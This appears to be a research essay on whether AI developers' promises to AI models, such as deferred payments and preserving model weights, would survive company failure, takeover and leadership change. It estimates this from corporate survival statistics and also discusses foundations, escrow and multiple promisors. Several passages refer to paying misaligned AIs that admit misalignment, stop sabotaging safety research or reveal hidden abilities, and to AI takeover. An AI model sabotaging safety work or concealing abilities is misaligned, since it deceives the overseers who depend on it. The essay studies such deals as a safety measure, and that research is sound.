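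That advantage depends on how the developer funds the foundation. Danish foundations keep most of their wealth in shares of the company they own. An AI's foundation should hold a broad mix of investments instead, because if it held mainly the developer's shares, a collapse in their value would wipe out most of the payment. The developer should also hand over the money while it is healthy, because an American bankruptcy court can reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made in the previous two years, and sometimes earlier ones.

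American private foundations must also pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which is a problem for money meant to be spent much later. If the investments earned 4% a year after inflation, these payments would shrink the fund by about 30% over thirty years. Trammell notes that trusts can avoid this rule.

In the Holdeen case, living people who wanted the money went to court, and the intended beneficiaries could not object because they did not exist yet. An AI whose weights are in storage could not object either, and no law would recognise it if it did. The foundation's charter would need to give someone the right to sue the trustees, ideally an organisation that the developer doesn't control. The foundation should also hold its own copies of the weights and the records of what the AI did, in case the developer fails.

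## Frontier AI developers since 2010

The companies most likely to make promises to AI models are few and young. Their history is too short to support a forecast for 2036 or 2056, but it can be used to adjust a forecast based on older companies.

The cohort consists of start-ups founded in 2010 or later to build general-purpose AI. Each trained a large model or raised more than $1 billion to train one, and was at some point among the best-known developers in its region. Deciding which companies were best known takes some judgement, because dozens of smaller ones have also trained a language model. The cohort excludes divisions of older companies, such as Meta's and Alibaba's AI laboratories, because they were never independent.

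| Company | Founded | Change of control | Lasting change of chief executive | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Google, 2014 | None | Part of Google |
| OpenAI | 2015 | None | None since 2019 | Private, plans to list in 2027 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Merger agreed, 2026 | 2025 | Joining Cohere |
| Cohere | 2019 | None | None | Private |
| Stability AI | 2019 | None | 2024 | Private |
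| Zhipu | 2019 | None | None | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Anthropic | 2021 | None | None | Listed on Nasdaq |
| Character.AI | 2021 | None, but Google hired its founders | 2024 | Private |
| MiniMax | 2021 | None | None | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Adept | 2022 | None, but Amazon hired much of its team | 2024 | Largely inactive |
| Inflection | 2022 | None, but Microsoft hired most of its staff | 2024 | Private |
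| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX, 2026 | None | Part of SpaceX |
| Mistral | 2023 | None | None | Private |
| 01.AI, Baichuan, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun | 2023 | None | None | Independent |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | None | 2025 | Private |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | None | None | Private |

A small private company can close or sell itself without much publicity, so the number of events in the table is a minimum.

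### The deals

- DeepMind, 2014: Google bought the London company for a reported £400 million.
- Inflection, March 2024: Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to the technology.
- Adept, June 2024: Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team, and licensed the technology.
- Character.AI, August 2024: Google hired the two founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion, which covered a licence and bought out investors.
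- OpenAI, October 2025: the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit parent still controls.
- xAI, March 2025 and February 2026: the company merged with the social network X, and SpaceX then bought the combined business at a valuation of $250 billion.
- Aleph Alpha, September 2026: the German company signed an agreement to merge with its Canadian rival Cohere.

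Three of these deals are hard to classify. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI kept their names and legal obligations, so they pass the successor test and, on paper, the independence test. But each company's chief executive and many of its researchers went to a larger company, which took on none of those obligations. Someone relying on an old pledge from Inflection could still have contacted the company, but hardly anyone who remembered making the pledge still worked there. Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it. The estimates below therefore count these hire-and-license deals both ways.

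The sale of xAI is a different kind of borderline case, because Elon Musk controlled both xAI and its buyer, SpaceX. It counts as a loss of independence here because xAI is no longer a separate business, and because SpaceX's directors have also answered to outside shareholders since the company listed in June 2026. Musk remains in overall charge, but all eleven researchers who founded xAI with him had left by the end of March 2026.

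*Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the two companies will merge and operate from Toronto and Berlin under Cohere's name. Cohere (2026) describes both as established providers of AI for governments and regulated industries. Cohere is clearly the stronger partner. Its recurring revenue reached $240 million a year in 2026, whereas Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023 and had already moved away from building frontier models. These figures come from 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, which adds that regulators still had to approve the deal. The counts below do not yet include the merger as an exit.

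OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and agreed to bring him back less than five days later. Two interim chief executives served in between. The table omits this episode because it lists only lasting changes.

### Counting events and company-years

Exposure is calculated as if every company was founded, and every event happened, in the middle of the year, with observation ending at the end of 2026. Anthropic therefore contributes 5.5 company-years, and DeepMind contributes four before its sale. For chief executives, OpenAI's exposure starts in 2019, when Altman took the post. The 95% intervals are exact intervals for a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events that occur independently.

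| Event | Number | Company-years | Hazard per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure without a successor | 0 | 112 | 0% | 0–3.3% |
| Change of owner | 2 | 99 | 2.0% | 0.2–7.3% |
| Change of owner or hire-and-license deal | 5 | 91.5 | 5.5% | 1.8–12.8% |
| Lasting change of chief executive | 6 | 95 | 6.3% | 2.3–13.7% |
| Any of the above | 8 | 82 | 9.8% | 4.2–19.2% |

Total company-years fall as the definition of an event widens, because each company is counted only until its first event. The last row has eight events rather than eleven because each of the three hire-and-license deals came with a change of chief executive.

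A hazard of 5.5% is close to the 5.8% that Daepp and colleagues found for listed companies and far below the 16% to 23% for ordinary technology start-ups. Investors' money is probably the main reason, since few start-ups can raise a billion dollars before they have a product. But the cohort has existed almost entirely during a boom, and shakeouts tend to come later in an industry's life.

The way the companies were chosen also makes them look more durable. A start-up that closed within its first year or so would rarely have become well known enough to enter the table. Leaving out the first year of all twenty companies raises the broader ownership hazard to 5/71.5, or 7.0%.

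With only five events, borderline cases also change the rate noticeably. Databricks, a data software company, bought the model-training company MosaicML in 2023. Adding MosaicML would make six events in 93.5 company-years, or 6.4%, and also counting the Aleph Alpha merger would raise the rate to about 7.5%. Leaving out xAI, on the grounds that Musk never lost control, would lower the original rate to 4.3%.

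None of the seven Chinese companies had an event in their combined 30.5 company-years. The others had five in 61 company-years, or 8.2% a year. At that rate, the Chinese companies would have had about an 8% chance of having no events, so the difference may be luck. It may also reflect how each country's large technology companies prefer to acquire talent. 01.AI and some others have scaled back their work on frontier models without a change of owner, and a company that has left the field may see less reason to keep its old models.

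The Poisson intervals are probably too narrow because the events were not independent. The three hire-and-license deals took place within about five months, while competition authorities were scrutinising takeovers by large technology companies. Hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology offered a way to avoid the usual merger review. A change in enforcement could make such deals much rarer, or lead buyers to purchase companies outright instead.

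### Combining the cohort with the longer record

Twenty companies are too few to support an estimate by themselves, but ignoring them would waste the only direct evidence. One standard compromise starts with a gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate using two numbers, a and b. These work as if someone had already seen a events in b company-years, so the starting estimate, or prior, is a/b. If the new data contain x events in T company-years, the updated estimate is

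(a + x) / (b + T)

For loss of independence, the prior is Daepp and colleagues' 5.8% a year. Counting all of their roughly 340,000 company-years would leave the 99 from AI developers with almost no influence on the estimate, which would make sense only if AI developers were ordinary listed companies. It is more reasonable to treat the older record as worth three events, or 3/0.058 = 52 company-years. The prior's 95% range is then 1.2% to 13.9% a year, which covers most of the distance between the rates for the twentieth century's industrial giants and the dot-com listings.

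The same approach applies to the other tests. The prior for closure is Loderer and Waelchli's failure rate of 2.2%. The prior for chief executives is 8%, the middle of the 5% to 11% range for founders of large companies. Each prior has the weight of three events.

| Event | Prior | Cohort | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure without a successor | 3 in 136 | 0 in 112 | 3/248 = 1.2% | 0.2–2.9% |
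| Closure or change of owner | 3 in 52 | 2 in 99 | 5/151 = 3.3% | 1.1–6.8% |
| The same, plus hire-and-license deals | 3 in 52 | 5 in 91.5 | 8/143.5 = 5.6% | 2.4–10.1% |
| Lasting change of chief executive | 3 in 37.5 | 6 in 95 | 9/132.5 = 6.8% | 3.1–11.9% |

The prior's weight hardly affects the 5.6% estimate, because the cohort and the listed companies happen to have similar rates. The choice of reference class matters much more. If the prior were the 1.5% a year of very large companies, with the same weight of 52 company-years, it would contribute 0.78 events and the estimate would fall to 5.78/143.5, or 4.0%. If it were the 18% a year of internet companies that listed in the dot-com boom, it would contribute 9.36 events and the estimate would rise to 10.0%. Anthropic has something in common with both groups, since it is a very large company that listed during a boom.

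The cohort can't show how the hazard will change with age. Only DeepMind and OpenAI are more than ten years old, and DeepMind has spent most of that time inside Google. OpenAI and Anthropic together have gone 17 company-years without a change of owner. That would not be surprising even if their true hazard were 10% a year.

### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the close (ABC News, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its updated filing of 2 November, which *Fortune* described, showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%.

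Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, about 3% of its revenue. The money from the listing would cover losses of that size for more than thirty years. The larger risk is its commitment to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This is eleven times what the listing raised and about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue keeps multiplying, the commitments will become small relative to it. If revenue levels off while they fall due, Anthropic could become insolvent even with many paying customers.

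Suppliers that expect hundreds of billions of dollars from a customer often gain more by renegotiating than by forcing it to close, so commitments on this scale don't necessarily make liquidation more likely. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when Stability AI ran short of cash. New investors put in money, suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt, and the company survived under a new chief executive. A pledge to a model would probably do badly in such a rescue, even if the company passed the successor test, because the new investors would be looking for costs to cut and the model would have no part in the negotiations.

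OpenAI's finances look weaker than Anthropic's. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* estimate that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including share-based pay. That is nearly 24 times Anthropic's loss, though only Anthropic's figure comes from a public filing. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, which it has since postponed to the first half of 2027. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by early November.

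OpenAI is a long way from collapse. Investors committed $122 billion in March 2026, and Radar Digital cites estimates that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. That $85 billion is about two-thirds of the March commitments and the $11 billion combined. OpenAI expects revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. But a company that needs outside money every year or two depends on investors' confidence, which a slump in AI shares could remove just when revenue was disappointing. Anthropic has already sold its shares, so it could wait longer before it needed more money.

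Investors are still backing smaller developers too. 中财网 reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. In a downturn, such companies would be the most obvious takeover targets, because many more buyers can afford €21 billion than $1.75 trillion.

### Governments

Governments increasingly care who owns AI developers, which probably makes sales to foreign buyers rarer. Cohere and Aleph Alpha sell "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that a government or company can run under its own control and its country's laws. The German retail group Schwarz is putting €500 million into the merged company and will supply it with computing power. A government that depends on such a developer has a reason to rescue it, but may attach conditions about management and ownership.

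Governments can also endanger a company. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an August 2026 federal court ruling that the American Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. The case shows that a developer can lose government business, and possibly customers who work with the government, over a political dispute. Chinese state-backed funds invested in Zhipu, while the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.

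Nationalisation would be the extreme case, and judging by Hannah's companies, it seems to happen more often to giants than to small firms. The successor might last a very long time, but a government that took over a developer for security reasons could classify or destroy the weights, and would have little interest in a previous owner's promise.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a body that is supposed to keep the company to its mission. After the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation controls the business through its power to appoint and remove every director, whereas most Danish industrial foundations control their companies by owning a majority of the shares.

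Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors through special shares that, according to Anthropic's listing documents, have no economic rights. The trustees therefore have no financial reason to favour a high-priced sale. The shares also give them no money with which to keep a promise if the company can't. Anthropic says the newest trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

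The formal right to choose directors may give less power in a crisis than it appears to. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its full legal authority to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many for jobs Microsoft had offered, and the board reinstated him. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. A trust that tried to make a developer honour an expensive pledge against the wishes of the developer's staff and investors might be in a similar position.

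Developers' corporate structures can also change. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to the non-profit. It replaced the cap with ordinary shares about six years later, in its 2025 restructuring. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024.

Outside enforcement seems to have preserved more of OpenAI's original commitment than the company's own rules did. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the non-profit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal powers to protect charitable assets. No public official has a comparable duty to protect a promise to an AI model, unless a developer puts the money or the model's weights into a charity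 that the attorneys general supervise.

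## The chance of a committed promisor after ten and thirty years

Each year before a promise made in 2026 falls due, the promisor can fail and leave no legal successor, lose its independence, or change its chief executive. The estimate combines the yearly rates for these three events, taken from the populations in the earlier sections.

### Choosing the rates

| Yearly risk | Low | Middle | High |
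|---|---|---|---|
| Failure without a legal successor | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Loss of independence, including failure | 2% | 5.8% | 10% |
| New chief executive at a company that stays independent | 5% | 11.2% | 12.8% |

The low column describes a company that is already very large. The column's failure rate comes from Hannah's companies of 1912, and its 2% for lost independence is within the range for the industrial leaders of 1955. British data give a similar figure. *On the Mortality of Companies* found that 53 of the 1984 members of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, were no longer in it in 2021. If all 53 had failed or been bought, the hazard would be 2.0% a year. The true rate may be lower, since some may only have shrunk.

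In the middle column, the 5.8% is Daepp and colleagues' rate for listed companies, which is almost the same as the combined estimate of 5.6% for AI developers with hire-and-license deals included. The 1.2% failure rate is the combined estimate for AI developers, and the 11.2% is Spencer Stuart's turnover rate for 2025.

The AI developers' record implies the 10% in the high column if the estimate starts from the internet companies that listed in the dot-com boom. The 3% is the result if every company that left the listed-company data without explanation had failed. For chief executives, the high figure is Kaplan and Minton's rate for changes made by boards at Fortune 500 companies between 1998 and 2005. Their higher figure of 14.9% also includes chief executives who lost their jobs in takeovers and bankruptcies, which the row above already covers.

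### Results for the three tests

In the middle case, a company has a 56% chance of staying independent for ten years, and if it does, the same chief executive has a 30% chance of still running it. The chance of both is 17%. Over thirty years, the two chances are 18% and 3%, so the chance of both is 0.5%.

| Test | Low, 2036 | Low, 2056 | Middle, 2036 | Middle, 2056 | High, 2036 | High, 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
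| Successor | 96% | 89% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 41% |
| Independence | 82% | 55% | 56% | 18% | 37% | 5% |
| Leader | 49% | 12% | 17% | 0.5% | 9% | 0.1% |

The successor row again assumes that buyers inherit obligations and fail as often as the companies they buy. The 12% in the leader row is too high for any real person, because it ignores age. If the company is still independent in 2056, a founder aged 45 in 2026 who is very hard to dismiss has about an 11% chance of still running it. The company has a 55% chance of still being independent, so the founder's overall chance is about 6%.

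### Takeovers and chief executives

A takeover usually removes the chief executive as well. Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack (2001) studied 311 American acquisitions announced between 1995 and 1997 in *What's In It For Me?*. About two-thirds of the acquired companies' chief executives left at the time of the merger, and 36% of those who stayed were gone within two years. So only about one in five still had any job at the merged company after two years, and very few ever ran it.

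Because of this overlap, a forecaster who multiplies the 56% chance of independence by a survival rate based on the full 14.9% would count takeovers twice and get 11% after ten years instead of 17%. Kaplan and Minton's total already covers everything in the leader test for Fortune 500 companies, and used alone it gives 20%.

Multiplying also assumes that the two risks are unrelated, meaning that a company about to be bought is no more likely than others to be changing its leader. Kaplan and Minton's results give this assumption some support. Boards replaced more chief executives after poor share performance, but the number who left through takeovers and bankruptcies was not significantly related to share performance.

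Studies that followed the same chief executives through every kind of exit provide a check on the middle case. In *CEO turnover after acquisitions*, Lehn and Zhao (2006) studied companies that made 714 acquisitions between 1990 and 1998. Within five years, boards had replaced 27% of the chief executives, takeovers had removed 16% and bankruptcy 4%, leaving 53% in place. In Kaplan and Minton's two groups of Fortune 500 chief executives, 35% and 24% remained after five years. The middle case predicts 41%, which falls between these results, so it is at least not badly wrong for ordinary large companies.

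The overlap between losing independence and losing the chief executive is clearest among the AI developers. Their separate rates for the two events add up to 11.8% a year, but the measured rate for either event was 9.8%, because some companies lost both in the same deal. At the measured rate, 38% of such companies would still be independent under the same chief executive after ten years, compared with 31% at the summed rate.

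### Averaging over uncertain hazards

Nobody knows which column of the table describes a particular developer, and averaging the three hazards before calculating survival gives too low an answer. Suppose 100 companies face a 2% annual hazard, another 100 face 5.8% and a third 100 face 10%. After thirty years, about 55, 18 and 5 of them are still independent, or 26% of the 300. The average hazard is 5.9%, and applying it to all 300 would leave only 17%. The difference arises because the riskier companies tend to lose their independence early, so about seven in ten of the survivors come from the safest group. Over ten years the difference is small, with 58% surviving instead of 55%.

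The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the hazard is. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) describes a proposal by Sozou, who assumed that possible hazards follow an exponential distribution, with low values the most likely. If k is the average hazard, the chance of surviving t years is then

1 / (1 + kt)

With k at 5.8%, this gives 63% after ten years and 36% after thirty. That seems too high for companies, because it implies about a 16% chance that the hazard is below 1% a year, which even Hannah's giants barely achieved. The narrower gamma distribution for AI developers in the previous section gives 22% after thirty years, compared with 19% if the hazard were known to be 5.6%.

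Averaging like this is right only if the uncertainty is about a lasting feature of the company, such as its size or who holds the votes. If every company has the same long-run hazard but goes through good and bad years, thirty years will include some of each, and 17% is the better figure. Both kinds of uncertainty exist, so the answer probably lies between 17% and 26%. The lasting kind seems more important for AI developers, because we don't yet know whether they will turn out like Siemens or like the carmakers of 1910.

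With equal weight on the three columns, the chance of a legal successor is 86% after ten years and 66% after thirty. The chance of independence is 58% after ten years and 26% after thirty. Putting half the weight on the middle column would lower the thirty-year chance of independence only to 24%.

For the leader test, the 11.2% in the middle column is too high for a company whose founder is still in charge. A founder of a large company has a 33% to 61% chance of still running it after ten years if it stays independent, and a 2% to 11% chance after thirty. Multiplying the middle of each range by the chance of independence gives about 27% for 2036 and between 1% and 2% for 2056. These are the best single estimates for a founder-led developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but they are slightly low. The votes that let founders block a takeover often also make them hard to dismiss, so founders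 at low risk of one tend to be at low risk of the other.

### The reference class matters more

The estimated share of companies still independent after thirty years depends far more on which companies are counted than on which formula is used. Changing the formula moves the estimate by about ten percentage points. It is 18% with a constant hazard of 5.8% a year, up to 26% with averaging, and 29% with Daepp and colleagues' curve for 1975 to 2009, which levels off.

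| Reference class | Hazard per year | Independent after 10 years | Independent after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large companies | 1.5% | 86% | 64% |
| AI developers combined with listed companies | 5.6% | 57% | 19% |
| Listed companies | 5.8% | 56% | 18% |
| Boom-time listings that become dominant | 18% for five years, then 1.5% | 38% | 28% |
| Boom-time listings that become ordinary | 18% for five years, then 5.8% | 30% | 10% |

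The fourth row shows a lower chance than the third after ten years but a higher one after thirty, which could not happen if both hazards were constant. A developer that has just listed in a boom could therefore be a worse prospect than an ordinary listed company for 2036 but a better one for 2056.

Which row to use depends on what kind of company an AI developer is, and more data on old companies would not settle that. Anthropic, a giant that listed in a boom, could belong in the first row or in either of the last two. The 64% figure suits a reader who is confident that Anthropic has already won its market, and the averaged 26% suits one who isn't. A smaller developer such as Mistral or Cohere is probably closer to the ordinary listed companies.

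### Would a successor keep the promise?

Passing a test is not the same as keeping a promise. The middle case divides 100 promises made in 2026 as follows.

| Who would have to keep the promise | 2036 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| The same chief executive at an independent company | 17 | fewer than 1 |
| A new chief executive at an independent company | 39 | 17 |
| A new owner | 33 | 52 |
| Nobody | 11 | 30 |

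The leader test counts every promise outside the first row as lost, which is too harsh. New chief executives often inherit colleagues who know what the company has promised. Kaplan and Minton cite earlier work by Mikkelson and Partch on two five-year periods. In one, 39% of companies changed their chief executive and 23% replaced their entire top management. In the other, 34% and 16% did. So at roughly half of the companies that changed their chief executive, some senior managers stayed.

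Few of a company's original executives stay long after a takeover. VCU News' *VCU study* (2008) reports that acquired companies lose 21% of their executives each year for at least ten years. If that rate applied equally to the original team, only about one in ten would remain after ten years. The successor test, which counts all the promises in the third row as safe, is therefore too lenient on any promise that depends on goodwill.

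A promise in the first row can also fail, because a leader who stays can run out of money or change their mind, as happened when Anthropic dropped its pause commitments.

No study measures how often companies keep informal pledges, so any adjustment relies on guesses. Suppose that an expensive, unenforceable payment has an 80% chance of being made if the same chief executive is in charge, 40% under a new one and 10% under a new owner. The overall chance is then 32% in 2036 and 12% in 2056. The 2056 figure is much higher than the 0.5% from the leader test because almost all of it comes from cases where people who didn't make the promise still keep it. Raising the guess for new owners from 10% to 30% would increase the 2056 figure from 12% to 23%. For a very long promise, the attitude of future owners therefore matters much more than the character of the person who made it.

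### If AI progress is fast

All these rates come from decades in which technology advanced at the pace of human research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that to end soon. On 10 November 2026, they all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

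If they are right, payment might fall due much sooner. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying AIs only after such a transition, because checking whether they had cooperated and rewarding them generously would both be extremely cheap by then. Suppose the transition were over by 2032. In the middle case, a promisor has a 71% chance of still being independent after six years, and a 35% chance of being both independent and under the same chief executive. The 35% is twice the ten-year figure for the leader test.

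The same events could make companies less durable. A government might take over a developer, one developer might absorb or ruin the others, or AI systems might make the decisions that chief executives make now. As many companies would still be independent after six years at a yearly hazard of 9.7% as after ten years at 5.8%. If a fast transition pushed the hazard above 9.7%, the earlier due date would no longer make up for the added risk. A hazard near 10% seems plausible in such a transition, since the internet companies of 1999 faced about twice that in a much smaller upheaval.

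The forecast is also unstable. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of such an AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The forecast changed mainly because of an outside estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. It also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues call for one, and if developers or governments followed their advice, the due date would be later.

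Spreading the estimate over several dates is better than picking one. If payment is equally likely to fall due in 2032 and in 2056, the chance that the promisor is independent at that time is the average of 71% and 18%, or about 44%. Someone who finds the AI Futures Project persuasive can put more weight on 2032, but the past record of companies still matters for the years before then.

### What a doubtful promise is worth

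At a 17% chance of payment, a developer would have to promise about six times as much to match a guaranteed payment if the AI is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. A risk-averse AI would want more. The last column of the table shows the multiple for an AI that values four times the money only twice as much.

| Chance of payment | Multiple needed if risk-neutral | Multiple needed if risk-averse |
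|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 56% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 32% | 3.1 | 10 |
| 17% | 5.9 | 35 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 40,000 |

An AI with modest needs may be impossible to compensate in this way. If it has no use for more than $300, a promise with a 17% chance of payment is worth at most $51 to it.

If both sides agree that the chance is 17%, the larger promise costs the developer nothing extra on average, because five times out of six nobody pays. But a developer that considers itself 90% likely to pay expects a promise of $590 to cost it $531, while the AI still values the promise at only $100. If the AI's help is worth $300 to the developer, there is no deal, even though both would have accepted a certain payment of $100. Larger promises are also more tempting to break, so raising the offer to make up for a low chance of payment can lower that chance further.

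The promisor's survival is only one of the AI's doubts. Forethought points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and that developers control much of what the systems see and believe. If an AI thought there was an even chance that the offer was a test, its 17% estimate would fall to 8.5% and the multiple would rise to about twelve. A developer can reduce this doubt by being honest about other things, but that doesn't make the developer more likely to be in business in 2056.

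These calculations also assume that the AI values money or something money can buy. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes this as an open question, but says some researchers think the answer doesn't matter as long as the offer changes how the AI behaves. If they are right, experiments would be a better guide than expected values to how much to offer.

### Prompt payment, escrow and several promisors

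A developer has more control over the delay and who holds the money than over its own lifespan. The table compares several arrangements using the middle hazards. The foundation rows use the working guess of a 1% yearly risk that a foundation closes or abandons its purpose.

| Arrangement | Chance of payment, due in 10 years | Chance of payment, due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Promise kept only by the same chief executive | 17% | 0.5% |
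| Promise kept by any independent company | 56% | 18% |
| Money held by a foundation | 90% | 74% |
| The same, with a further 1% yearly risk of seizure | 82% | 55% |
| Four companies, each liable for the full sum | 96% | 54% |
| The same, with a 20% risk per decade of a shock that ends them all | 79% | 42% |

The same chief executive has about a 99% chance of still being in place a month later, so paying within a month removes nearly all of the risk in this table. Redwood Research recommends prompt payment when an AI can show immediately that its behaviour has improved, partly because each kept promise adds to a record that later models can learn about. Prompt payment helps even if it covers only part of the sum. If a payment due in 2036 has a 17% chance of being made, an offer of $30 now and $70 in 2036 is worth about $42 to a risk-neutral AI, compared with $17 for an offer of $100 in 2036.

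The payment should also be hard to take back. A balance in an account the developer opened for the AI is nearly as uncertain as a promise, because the AI has no legal right to it and the developer or a court could reclaim it. Nobody can reclaim a donation that a charity has already spent or computing time that the AI has already used. There is therefore a strong case for small, irreversible payouts when people can immediately check the AI's side of the bargain, for instance when it points out a security hole or demonstrates a hidden ability.

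It is weaker for the help that developers may want most. Nobody can tell in a week whether an AI has stopped sabotaging safety research, and an AI that has already been paid has less reason to keep cooperating. An AI that mainly cares about the distant future might also want something now that would be dangerous to give it, such as lasting influence.

Escrow suits these cases better. Suppose a developer wants to offer the equivalent of a guaranteed $100 in 2056. If the promise is unsecured and has an 18% chance of being paid, the developer would have to promise about $570. If a foundation with a 74% chance of staying faithful holds the money, $135 is enough. About $42 set aside in 2026 would grow to that amount at a return of 4% a year after inflation, provided the foundation's legal form lets it keep its returns. The developer has to hand over the $42 immediately, and its willingness to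 do so is a good test of whether it means the promise.

Escrow works less well for open-ended help. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* suggests that people could promise to help AIs with whatever harmless things the AIs want in the long term. A foundation can hold money for this, but someone in 2056 would still have to decide what counts as harmless.

Governments are the main threat to money in escrow. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations through which AIs could own assets, and cites as an advantage that the law could confiscate a misaligned AI's assets. This safeguard is sensible, but it conflicts with deals that pay an AI to admit it is misaligned, because the admission would be grounds for confiscating the payment. Money for such deals would need protection from seizure based on the AI's confession, even if the law could still seize it for later misconduct.

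Adding promisors raises the expected payment only if each of them owes the whole amount. If four developers each promised a quarter of $100, the AI could still expect $56 after ten years, although the risk of getting nothing would fall from 44% to 4%. If each owed the full $100, at least one would probably be left to pay it. However, AI developers share investors, suppliers and regulators, so one slump or government decision could affect all of them, as the last row of the table shows. A mixed group, such as a developer, an insurer and a university in different countries, would be safer than four developers but harder to recruit, because an insurer would want a premium for guaranteeing a developer's promise.

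Several parties can also help with enforcement. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* warns that AIs might not trust human courts to enforce their rights against humans, even if the law let them sue. A contract between people avoids this problem. If a developer signed an agreement with three charities, each entitled to damages if the developer failed to pay the AI, the charities would have standing and a reason to sue. Such an agreement protects much better against a successor's refusal to pay than against insolvency, since damages from a bankrupt company may be worth little.

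### The promise to keep model weights

Anthropic's pledge to store its models' weights differs from a promised payment in two ways that affect the estimate. Storage is cheap, so a successor needs less goodwill to keep the pledge. But the company has to keep it every year, whereas with a payment the promisor has to be willing only on the day it falls due, because no later owner can restore a model once someone has deleted the last copy.

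This makes it more useful to ask how often each kind of change would lead to deletion. Suppose that a failure always loses the weights, that one new owner in four deletes them, and that one new chief executive in twenty does. In the middle case, takeovers happen at 5.8% minus 1.2%, or 4.6% a year, so the yearly risk is

1.2% + 4.6% × 0.25 + 11.2% × 0.05 = 2.9%

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
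| Yearly risk of losing the weights | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Weights still stored in 2036 | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| Weights still stored in 2056 | 73% | 42% | 20% |

The deletion rates are guesses. Halving the rates for new owners and new chief executives would raise the middle figure for 2056 from 42% to 54%. The rates may well be too high for a company as large as Anthropic, for which storage would be a negligible expense. But a new owner could delete the weights for other reasons, such as fear of theft or a legal dispute over the training data.

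The promise lasts only as long as the company, so losing the weights would not always break it. In the middle case, the weights have a 58% chance of being gone by 2056. This combines a chance of about 34% that someone deletes them while Anthropic or its successor is still in business and a chance of about 24% that they are lost after the company fails. The constitution's later commitment to try to preserve the weights beyond the company's life applies only if the company fails first. If that effort succeeded half the time and the rescued weights then stayed safe, the chance that the weights still exist in 2056 would rise from 42% to 54%.

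A buyer that absorbed Anthropic completely in a merger could argue that the lifetime of Anthropic as a company had ended, and the promise with it. That argument would fail if the buyer kept Anthropic as a subsidiary. Anthropic could rule it out by stating that the promise binds any company that acquires the weights, and by writing the same condition into its contracts when it licenses or sells them.

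Giving an independent archive a second copy of a model's weights would help more than any change to the promise's wording. If the archive had the same 1% yearly risk as a foundation, and that risk were independent of Anthropic's, there would be an 85% chance of at least one copy surviving until 2056, compared with 42% for Anthropic's copy alone. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, which is a serious objection for a recent model but much less serious for one that freely available models have long since overtaken. Anthropic could therefore hand over each model's weights some years after retiring it.
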